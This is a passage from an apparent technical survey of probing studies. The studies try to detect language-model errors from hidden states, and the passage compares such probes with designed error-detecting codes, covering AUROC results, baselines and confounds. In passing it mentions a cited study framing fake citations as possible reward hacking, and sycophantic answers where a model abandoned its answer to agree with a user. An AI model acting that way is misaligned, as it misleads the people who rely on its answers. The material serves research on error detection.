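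The difference between a designed code and a learned one is clearest when an error is small and plausible. Changing "1648" to "1643" flips three bits in the standard encoding of text, and Ethernet's CRC catches any three-bit error in an ordinary packet, however similar the two years are. A language model may well have similar hidden states for the two years, and both are valid things for it to represent.

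| | Designed code | Learned representation |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | A designer, before anyone sends a message | Training, with no written rule |
| Values | Discrete, usually bits | Usually continuous |
| Spacing of valid states | At least *d* flips between any two | Uneven, with similar things often close together |
| Noise assumed | A specified kind, such as independent flips | Whatever occurred in training, which may be almost none |
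| Guarantee | Detects every error of up to *d* − 1 flips | None, only success rates in the cases tested |
| Independence of the check from the message | The same rule applies to every message, and the receiver recomputes the check | The same weights and input shape both the answer and any sign of error |
| Plausible near-misses | Caught if the change in transit is at most *d* − 1 flips | Often accepted as valid |

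## Probing studies that read correctness from hidden states

Most of the redundancy that training leaves in a language model protects an answer but does not indicate whether it is wrong. The hidden states may still contain signs of an error that later layers do not use, and a probe can detect them. Since 2023, researchers have tried this on many models and kinds of question. Their best results are the strongest evidence that models have an internal error signal.

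### Building a probe

Most of the studies train their probes much as *LUMOS* did, but on responses the model wrote itself. They label each response right or wrong by matching it against the known answer, asking another model to compare the two or, for programs, running tests. They then record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, fit a linear classifier, and calculate its AUROC on questions not used to fit it or to choose the layer and token.

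A logistic regression with coefficients *w* and a constant *b* estimates the probability of an error from the hidden state *h* as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *w*·*h* is the weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and 0.5, and fitting gave *w* = (1.2, −0.8) and *b* = −0.3. The sum would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.7, and *p* would be 0.85. The list *w* also defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a state lies along it, the more suspect the answer.

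A probe with thousands of coefficients and only a few thousand training examples can fit chance patterns in its training data. Penalising large coefficients reduces this risk, and testing on held-out questions measures how much overfitting remains. All the responses to a question must be on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising the question.

In an influential early study, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for one language model and 83% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. The same classifier reached only 54% on the hidden states of BERT, an older and smaller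 language model, so the wording of the sentences was only a weak clue to whether they were true.

The probe did worse on 245 sentences that one of the models had written. Its accuracy was 56–64%, depending on the layer, and rose to at most 71% after Azaria and Mitchell adjusted the threshold for calling a sentence true.

A model produces one token at a time and cannot go back, which may be why it can write a false statement even when its hidden states indicate that the statement is false. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". Each word is plausible after the ones before it, but few true endings remain, and GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

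### The tokens that contain the answer

Azaria and Mitchell read the hidden state at the end of a short sentence, but models usually write longer answers. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) called such tokens "exact answer tokens" and tested whether probes work better when they read the hidden state there.

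Four models with 7 or 8 billion weights responded freely to questions from ten datasets. Where a simple text search could not find the short answer inside a response, another language model extracted it. The table gives AUROCs for one of the four, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on trivia questions, on sentences where it had to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to, and on arithmetic problems.

| Source of the score | Trivia | Pronouns | Arithmetic |
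|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The correctness signal is strong at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. It weakens as the response begins, peaks at the answer, and rises again slightly near the end of the response. The gain from 0.72 to 0.92 on arithmetic appears once there is an answer to assess, which is when a check bit would become useful.

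The probe does not always beat simpler measures. For the base version of the same model, which was not trained to follow instructions, the lowest probability among the answer tokens scored 0.85 on trivia, and the probe scored 0.84.

Orgad and colleagues also tested which kinds of error can be detected from hidden states. They sampled 30 answers to each question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden states of a single response. On trivia, the probes recognised questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84–0.90. For questions where at least half of the samples gave the same wrong answer, the AUROC was only 0.59–0.67. Guessing is thus much easier to detect from hidden states than consistent error, as one would expect if many of the consistent errors are learned.

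On arithmetic and pronoun questions, the AUROC for consistent errors was higher, between 0.69 and 0.91. The right answer to those questions follows from the question itself, so the network may compute some of the information needed to detect that its answer is wrong.

In *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "confused" hallucinations, in which the internal computation is unstable, from "stubborn" ones, in which the layers settle on an answer too early. They say earlier methods based on internal states cannot detect the stubborn kind. Their detector also treats early settling as a warning sign.

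### Right answers that the model does not give

Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once. The probe gave "Blaenavon" the highest score, so the right answer was recoverable from the model's hidden states and its usual answer was a retrieval error.

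This was one of the trivia questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. On these questions, its default answer (the one it produces by always choosing the most probable next token) was right 11% of the time. Picking one of the 30 sampled answers at random would have been right 15% of the time, and picking the one with the highest probe score was right 53% of the time.

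Over all the trivia questions, the gain was smaller. The default answers were 63% correct, a majority vote among the samples 67%, and the probe's choices 71%. On arithmetic, the probe raised accuracy from 55% to 70%. It did not help the base version of Mistral on trivia, where the probe's choices were 62% correct and the default answers 63%. Using the probe can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually got right, a majority vote was 99% correct and the probe's choices 89%.

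A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones across many questions may only be measuring uncertainty. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question. It pairs every right answer with every wrong one and defines the model's knowledge, *K*, as the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the right answer higher. *K* measures external knowledge if the score uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge if it uses the hidden states.

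One of their questions was which company produced the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives three scores for each of six answers from the model Gemma 2 9B. The middle score is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
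| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so *K* = 1. But its scores are estimated probabilities of being correct, and the highest is below 0.5. An alarm set at 0.5 would reject all six answers, including the two right ones. A probe can therefore rank candidates perfectly and still be unreliable for deciding whether a single answer is correct.

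The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with three models and 1,000 sampled answers per question. If the correct answer was not among the samples, Gekhman and colleagues added it. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe ranked the pairs better than the best external score. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A 40% gap would mean, for example, 70 pairs in the right order out of 100 instead of 50. The comparison covers only the external scores they tried, so a better one could narrow the gap.

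For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts. The probe could have learned to favour likely answers, because the right answers in its training set were mostly ones the model gave by default and the wrong ones came from more random sampling. But that preference cannot explain this result, because it would have ranked an answer the model never gives near the bottom.

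Choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% for the default answers to 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3% with the same samples, so this method often missed a right answer that was available.

### A difference between two averages

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied what a linear probe responds to. They gave three models right and wrong responses from three datasets and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They then subtracted the average state for the right responses from the average state for the wrong ones. The result, δ, is the direction of the mean shift.

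| What the classifier reads | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| All the numbers, no penalty on large coefficients | 0.928 |
| All the numbers, strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Everything except δ | 0.499 |

Along δ, the averages for correct and incorrect responses are *d* = 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart. For two bell curves with that separation, the formula Φ(*d*/√2) gives an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87, and the AUROCs for the nine combinations of model and dataset fall in that range. The difference between the averages accounts for less than 3% of the total variation in the hidden states, so most of the variation between responses is unrelated to correctness.

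A simple example shows how δ alone can give only 0.834 even though no probe works without it. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is *s* + *t* and the second is *t*, where *s* tends to be higher for wrong answers and *t* varies with the topic. Only the first number has a different average for right and wrong answers, so δ points along it, but the variation in *t* makes the difference harder to detect. Subtracting the second number from the first leaves *s*, so a probe that reads both numbers does better than one that reads only the first, even though the second is useless by itself.

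The collapse to 0.499 also doesn't show whether the network computes the signal in one place or in many. Once the two averages coincide, every weighted sum of the numbers has the same average for right and wrong answers, so a linear classifier has nothing to fit. Any signal that a linear probe can read would disappear in either case.

Nonlinear classifiers performed about as well as linear ones. When Lee and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network, the AUROC changed by at most 0.002. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports differences of at most 0.01 in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Across 25 models, the AUROC also rose with model size, from 0.86–0.91 for those with fewer than 2 billion weights to nearly 0.98 for one with 70 billion.

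All of these scores come from responses that the datasets supplied. In a small trial, Lee and colleagues took the direction δ from supplied responses and applied it to the model's own answers to questions from the same dataset. The AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477, slightly worse than chance. To check its own output, a network would need a pattern that marks false answers it writes, and this pattern, if it exists, is evidently different from the one that marks false responses it reads.

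### Predicting whether a program will work

Programming is a good test of probes on a model's own output because running a program shows whether it is correct. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tested a model with 4 billion weights on 444 tasks, and the model solved 40% of them at the first attempt. A probe on the hidden state at the prompt's last token predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881.

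Longer prompts often describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone scored 0.657. To correct for this, the study used a linear fit to predict each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions. The probe still scored 0.842 on what was left. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a hard task can have a short prompt, so the probe may still have been detecting difficulty rather than correctness.

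If so, the difficulty is at least partly specific to the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also predicted success in mathematics and programming from hidden states before the model wrote anything. The difficulty its probes measured varied between models and differed systematically from human ratings.

The same programming study gave the model up to four more tries at each failed task and showed it the error message each time. The model repaired only 20 of 266 programs. Most of the failures therefore do not look like slips the model could easily fix, so the probe was probably detecting the limits of the model's ability more than correctable errors.

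Probes that read the finished program can respond to what the model wrote. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026), they reached 0.90 at best on the same kind of task, but generally did worse on real software projects. Klassert also tried to locate the faults, much as Hamming's syndrome gives the position of a flipped bit. In programs already known to be wrong, the three lines the probe rated most suspect included a fault 81% of the time in the best setting. It was much harder to find faulty lines without first knowing which programs were wrong.

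*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha et al., 2026) found a similar signal in six diffusion language models, which fill in partly hidden text over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. Tests that slightly changed what a program does suggested that the probes responded to correctness and not just to style. However, the probes did not consistently outperform the models' own confidence.

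### Transfer to other kinds of question

An error signal as general as a check bit would work on any subject. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most of the scores were above 0.5. The test was lenient because they also counted a probe that ranked the answers in reverse order as a success, even though someone using the probe on new questions would not know to reverse its ranking.

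Most of the probes' apparent transfer between tasks disappeared when Orgad and colleagues compared them with the lowest logit among the answer tokens. This baseline needs no training and usually did as well. The probes beat it only when transferring between tasks that call on similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions or different tasks that require common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several separate signals of truthfulness, each tied to a skill.

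Later results fit this pattern. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems worked nearly as well on another. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applied a probe trained on general true and false statements to model-written citations, some of them invented. The probe scored up to 0.95 on the general statements but 0.434 on the citations, where no layer gave more than 0.528.

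Adding the word "not" to a statement can be enough to make a probe fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, and they were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. On negated versions of the same statements, probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they rated nearly every true statement as less likely to be true than the false ones. They were probably detecting whether the words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do even in "Paris is not in France". Probes in the middle layers handled both forms.

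*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a general signal may exist even when a probe trained on one kind of data fails on another. The study tested a 70-billion-weight model on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. They scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, on sycophantic answers, where the model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. But a single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them.

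A probe trained on one subject can miss a general signal of falsehood because its training data doesn't distinguish that signal from ones specific to the subject. Suppose one number in the hidden state is higher for every false statement, and another is higher only for false statements about chemistry. A probe trained on chemistry will use both, but the second adds only noise when the probe is applied to geography. If the training data covers several subjects, the first number predicts falsehood more reliably than the second.

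The angle between two probe directions can also be a misleading measure of whether the probes detect the same signal. Ying and colleagues point out that hidden states hardly vary along most of their thousands of dimensions, so differences between probes in those dimensions have almost no effect on the scores. The ordinary angle explained 56% of the variation in how well their probes transferred, while a version that gives more weight to the dimensions with more variation explained 98%. Lee and colleagues found that their mean-shift directions for different datasets were nearly at right angles, but this may not mean that the signals are unrelated.

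Training probes on a mixture of datasets also helps them on new data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on three datasets and tested them on a fourth. In three of the models, this raised the AUROC by 23 to 42 percentage points compared with probes trained on a single dataset. This gain was measured only on the datasets tested and doesn't guarantee that other kinds of error will lie along the same direction.

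### Fitted directions and parity checks

Researchers fit a probe's direction to labelled errors, so the direction depends on which errors the sample contains and whether the labels are right. Unlike a parity check, a probe has no guaranteed detection rate for any kind of error. An AUROC of 0.95 is an average over a test set, so a probe with that score may still miss some rare type of error every time.

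The best threshold for a probe's graded score can also change from one set of answers to another. When Azaria and Mitchell moved from prepared sentences to ones the model had written, the best threshold for accepting a sentence as true rose from the usual 0.5 to between 0.81 and 0.91. They needed labelled examples of the new sentences to find the new threshold.

Even a well-placed threshold produces many false alarms when errors are rare. The detector described earlier flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 260, of which only 80 (31%) are wrong. That share varies greatly with the error rate, rising as errors become more common.

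| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |

Researchers often test probes on sets in which about half the answers are wrong, as in the first row. A model in everyday use may have an error rate closer to that in the second or third row.

The detector can still help people decide what to check. In the second row, it leaves 740 answers unflagged, and only 20 of them (2.7%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all the answers. However, it also flags 180 right answers, which people then have to review or discard.

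Better models make fewer errors, so a larger share of a probe's flags will be false unless the probe improves too. Suppose a probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves and the AUROC is 0.98, about the highest that Lee and colleagues measured. A threshold that catches 80% of the wrong answers then also flags about 2% of the right ones. If 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the probe flags 8 of them, along with about 19 right answers.

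## Control experiments on what the probes pick up

A probe can have a high AUROC without detecting an internal check. The model's output scores or the wording of its answer may contain the same information, or the probe may be detecting whether the question is hard or whether the model is recalling a stored fact. Several recent studies tested these explanations by giving another predictor the same task as the probe.

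### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 small logic problems to a language model with 0.6 billion weights. Each problem listed premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO as to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually an added or removed negation.

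Villuri and colleagues used problems built from 30 forms of argument, each filled in with 20 different topics. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, whether or not the conclusion was valid, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. They trained the probe on 29 forms and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every form, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a form it had seen.

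The probe could still have been detecting sentences that sound wrong. With the premises removed, a probe scored 0.817 from the conclusion alone, so much of the signal came from the conclusion's plausibility. Negations were especially easy to detect this way. Other invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid one but swapped the roles of the things described. For these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them, so the hidden states must also reflect whether the conclusion fits the premises.

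### From hidden state to margin to answer

So far, this looks like a clear case of a model that knows more than it shows. But Villuri and colleagues also examined the logit margin, which here is the score for YES minus the score for NO:

*m* = *u* · *h*

Here, *h* is the hidden state at the last layer, and *u* is the difference between the two lists of weights the model uses to score YES and NO. A model restricted to these two words answers YES if the margin *m* is above zero and NO if it is below. Each step from hidden state to margin to answer can lose information about validity but cannot add any, by the data-processing inequality, so measuring the information at each step shows where the model loses it.

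| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy of the answers | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with an adjusted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

In the smallest model, most of the information reaches the margin and is lost at the last step. Valid conclusions usually get higher margins than invalid ones, but all the margins are positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one 2.4, for example, the model answers YES to both, but a threshold of 2.9 would separate them. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 forms of argument and applied it to the thirtieth, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

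No other threshold would do much better. The average margins for valid and invalid conclusions are 1.72 standard deviations apart, and two bell curves that far apart overlap enough to limit accuracy to Φ(1.72/2), or about 81%.

Giving the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect as adjusting the threshold. The average margin moved almost exactly to zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the ranking of the problems by margin stayed largely the same. The average margin also explained most of the effect of changing the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

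The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in the smallest model, 0.010 and 0.008 in the two larger ones. Anyone with the output scores can therefore get nearly all of this signal without a probe. Since the margin provides no second-order confidence, a probe that mostly reproduces it is a poor candidate for a check bit, however high its AUROC.

### Three kinds of failure and a maze

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers contain no information about what is correct.

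| Situation | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What can recover the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Adjusting the threshold |
| Concealment | About 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
| Absence | Low | Low | Neither |

The smallest model's failure on the logic problems was mostly miscalibration, with a little concealment. The table does not cover some other failures. When the model with 4 billion weights had to answer with the arbitrary letters A and B, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options. The margin ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, as if the two letters had swapped meanings, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. The model with 8 billion weights sometimes wrote neither YES nor NO when it could respond freely, which lowered its accuracy to 84.8%.

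The diagnosis is meaningful only if a probe detects no signal when none exists. Villuri and colleagues checked this with a task that the smallest model could barely do. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as 3 units left and 2 units up, and the model must judge whether the ant ends at a stated position, such as (−3, 2). Each false position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so true and false positions had the same distribution. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

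The model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the hidden states contained almost no information a linear probe could use. With two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. This gap of 0.12 is larger than on the logic problems and is the clearest sign of concealment in the study, although neither score is high.

### What the text gives away

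Most probing studies let the model write freely, so the wording can contain clues to correctness that a one-word answer could not. When Villuri and colleagues asked the models to write the conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. For the model with 4 billion weights, the text features scored 0.947 under strict grading and the hidden states scored 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be detected from the text alone.

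The grading method can also create a false signal. Villuri and colleagues first marked a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference answer. This label depends partly on wording, so any hidden state that reflects the wording will predict it. Under these labels, the probe and the text features scored about the same, at 0.856 and 0.870.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a related problem in the public datasets for comparing detectors. Four of the six they examined put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the answers' words reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to a model, so a probe with the same score on that dataset may only be picking up differences in wording.

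The text does not explain every result. On HaluBench, where models wrote their own answers, the word comparison and the detectors that do not learn from labelled errors performed at chance. Two probes trained on labelled errors, including the design by Azaria and Mitchell, still reached 0.91. On a third dataset, RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, none of the 22 methods did significantly better than chance.

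That last result may reflect the small sample, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 responses from RAGTruth. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth's training set and reports scores of 0.77 to 0.84 for summaries, the dataset's hardest type of task. It also had a second model read the responses and applied the probes to that model's hidden states instead of those of the model that wrote them. This lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02. The second model sees the same text but not the process that produced the response, so a capable reader must be able to recover from the text most of what these probes detect.

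For models that write out long chains of reasoning, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested a classifier based on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or goes back a step. The classifier scored 0.77–0.78, compared with 0.81 for a probe. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved on the features alone, so the probe and the features carry overlapping but not identical information.

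### Adding hidden states to the output signals

A comparison between two separate detectors can be misleading, because detectors with the same AUROC may catch different errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore measured how much hidden states improve a detector that already uses the available output information:

gain = AUROC(output signals + hidden states) − AUROC(output signals)

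Li and colleagues' baseline combines five groups of signals: which answer the model gave, the form of the response, its full text, the prompt, and confidence measures. The confidence measures include token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers to the same question. A logistic regression turns each group into a score, and another combines the five scores. To measure the gain from hidden states, they added a sixth score based on them and left everything else the same.

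The experiments tested two models, Qwen with 7 billion weights and Llama with 8 billion, on questions about computer security. In the recall task, the models read the description of an attack technique or a software weakness and had to give its catalogue number. A response counted as wrong only if it contained an invented number, so a real number for the wrong entry passed. The other task used multiple-choice questions.

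| Task and model | Output signals | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The hidden states alone did much better on recall than on multiple choice, but they added far less to the baseline on recall because of a ceiling effect. For Qwen, a different way of reading the hidden states raised the gain on recall, but only to 0.004. The baseline with all the output signals already had an AUROC of 0.989, so even a perfect detector could have gained only 0.011. The catalogue number in the response was enough to predict Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983. The classifier may have memorised which numbers were fake, since the same numbers could appear in both the training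 and the test data, but the study did not separate this from other explanations.

Given this limit, a fairer comparison uses one minus the AUROC, which is the share of pairs that a detector puts in the wrong order. For Llama on multiple choice, adding the hidden states lowered this share from 23.1% to 19.3%, a relative reduction of 17%. For Qwen on recall, it fell from 1.11% to 0.95%, a reduction of 14%. The reductions in the other two rows of the table were 14% and 16%. By this measure, the hidden states helped about equally on both tasks, even though the gains in AUROC differ by a factor of ten or more.

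A modified version of the recall task supports this interpretation. Li and colleagues divided the catalogue numbers into five blocks, redefined the errors within each block and tested on one block at a time. The output signals then scored only 0.81, and the hidden states added 0.029, which is again about 15% of the gap to a perfect score of 1.

The gain also depends on how good the baseline is. When Li and colleagues removed the confidence measures from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, the baseline's score fell to 0.568 and the gain rose to 0.257, but the combined detector scored only 0.825, down from 0.849. A study that compares hidden states with a weak baseline can therefore report a larger gain for a worse detector.

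Hidden states can improve error detection on average without helping with the errors that matter most here, the ones a model makes with high confidence. Li and colleagues planned to measure the gain at each level of confidence, but a fault in the stored token probabilities prevented it. Small samples also make the gain uncertain. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports that hidden states raised the AUROC for predicting when a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics questions from 0.705 to 0.772. With 135 groups of questions, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137.

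### Hard questions and hurried answers

A probe that reads the hidden states before the model has given an answer may be detecting how hard the question is rather than whether the model will get it wrong. Jan Kirin tested this possibility in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. The one in this study has 2.6 billion weights and runs its 48 layers four times. The questions gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin used only responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

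On the first set of questions, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with only 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. But the model more often gets questions wrong when they need longer proofs, and token confidence does not capture this.

Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new questions and gave the baseline six facts about each one, including the length of the proof and the number of rules. Token confidence and these facts together scored 0.681, and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Combining all of them raised the score to 0.734, so the hidden states added 0.053, compared with 0.153 when the baseline contained only token confidence. The 95% interval for the 0.053 gain just includes zero, and part of the drop from 0.153 may come from a change in how Kirin combined the predictors. The baseline was also demanding,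 because one of the six facts was which option is correct, and nobody would know that in practice.

Difficulty cannot explain everything the probe detected, though. Kirin also compared 73 pairs, each made up of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of the pairs, while the baseline did so in 52%.

In 78% of the full set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe ordered 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. The hidden states therefore seem to reflect that the model is about to commit to an answer too soon. This is a useful warning sign, but it does not check the answer's content and would miss a mistake that the model reaches slowly.

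The visible text contained much the same information. A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens ordered 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. The probe's result also did not clearly extend to other settings. The probe ordered 53% of the pairs correctly on school mathematics problems and 57% on a sister model, and both 95% intervals include chance.

The role of difficulty also varies between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared predictors that use only the question's text, subject and expected difficulty with probes that read the hidden state just before the model starts to answer. On Kazei's own set of questions, the probes for one small model, Qwen, were more accurate than the best of these predictors by about 3 percentage points or less. For a 3-billion-weight version of Llama, the advantage was 21–25 points on two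 standard sets of general-knowledge questions, or 2.2 and 5.7 times Qwen's advantage on the same questions.

When Kazei trained a probe on one dataset and applied it to another, about 81% of Llama's advantage remained, so the probe was not just learning which topics are hard for the model. Kazei points out that Llama's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly. No similar stage appears in published descriptions of the other models in the study.

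### Errors that resemble correct recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues ask how the errors that probes catch differ from those they miss. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. It can also lead the model to give Chicago as his birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu. If the prompt names a person the model has learned nothing about, the model may produce a city that has no connection with the name.

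Cheang and colleagues call the first kind of error an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated one. Attention normally carries information about the person from the tokens of the name to the last token, where the model predicts the answer. To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers blocked this path and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. They labelled an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

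The test used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Llama answered 3,506 correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. For each type of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers.

| What the detector uses (Llama) | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
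| Hidden states of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five detectors identified unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. Wikipedia page views, which can be counted without access to the model, identified unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. Unassociated errors resemble the guess at a stranger's birthday, and the difference between the two types matches the one Orgad and colleagues found between scattered guesses and consistent errors.

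The labelling method is partly circular. An error counts as associated only if blocking attention from the name has a large effect, so by definition this path matters about as much for associated errors as for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer evidence that does not depend on the label. Corrupting the hidden states of the name or of the last token had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers. Both were also more common for famous people. For the people with the most page views, 52% of answers were correct and 14% were associated errors, compared with 5% and 1% for those with the fewest.

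The circularity partly explains the high scores in the table's second column. The label selects unassociated errors for their weak dependence on the name, so a probe that detects this dependence will separate them from most correct answers. But the label does not stop a probe from separating associated errors from correct answers. If the last token's hidden state contained a strong linear sign of falsehood, a probe trained on 1,000 examples of each should have found it. This probe read only the last layer, however, and earlier layers might have given a better score.

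An associated error resembles the corruption of 0110011 into 1000011, which turns one codeword into another. When it makes such an error, the model retrieves information about the person, carries it to the end of the prompt and produces a fitting name or date, just as it does when the answer is right. A check for these steps would therefore miss the error. An unassociated error is more like a random string, which usually breaks at least one rule of the code.

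The comparison with error-detecting codes is inexact, because a corruption that turns one codeword into another leaves a syndrome of zero, while an AUROC of 0.69 means that associated errors leave some trace. The "associated" label also covers both retrieval errors and learned ones. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may also have stored Honolulu, and comparing the two answers could then reveal the mistake.

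### Training a model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn to act on the difference. They trained one copy of Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors, and another to refuse 1,000 that had led to associated ones. They also trained both copies to repeat Llama's original answers to 1,000 prompts it had answered correctly.

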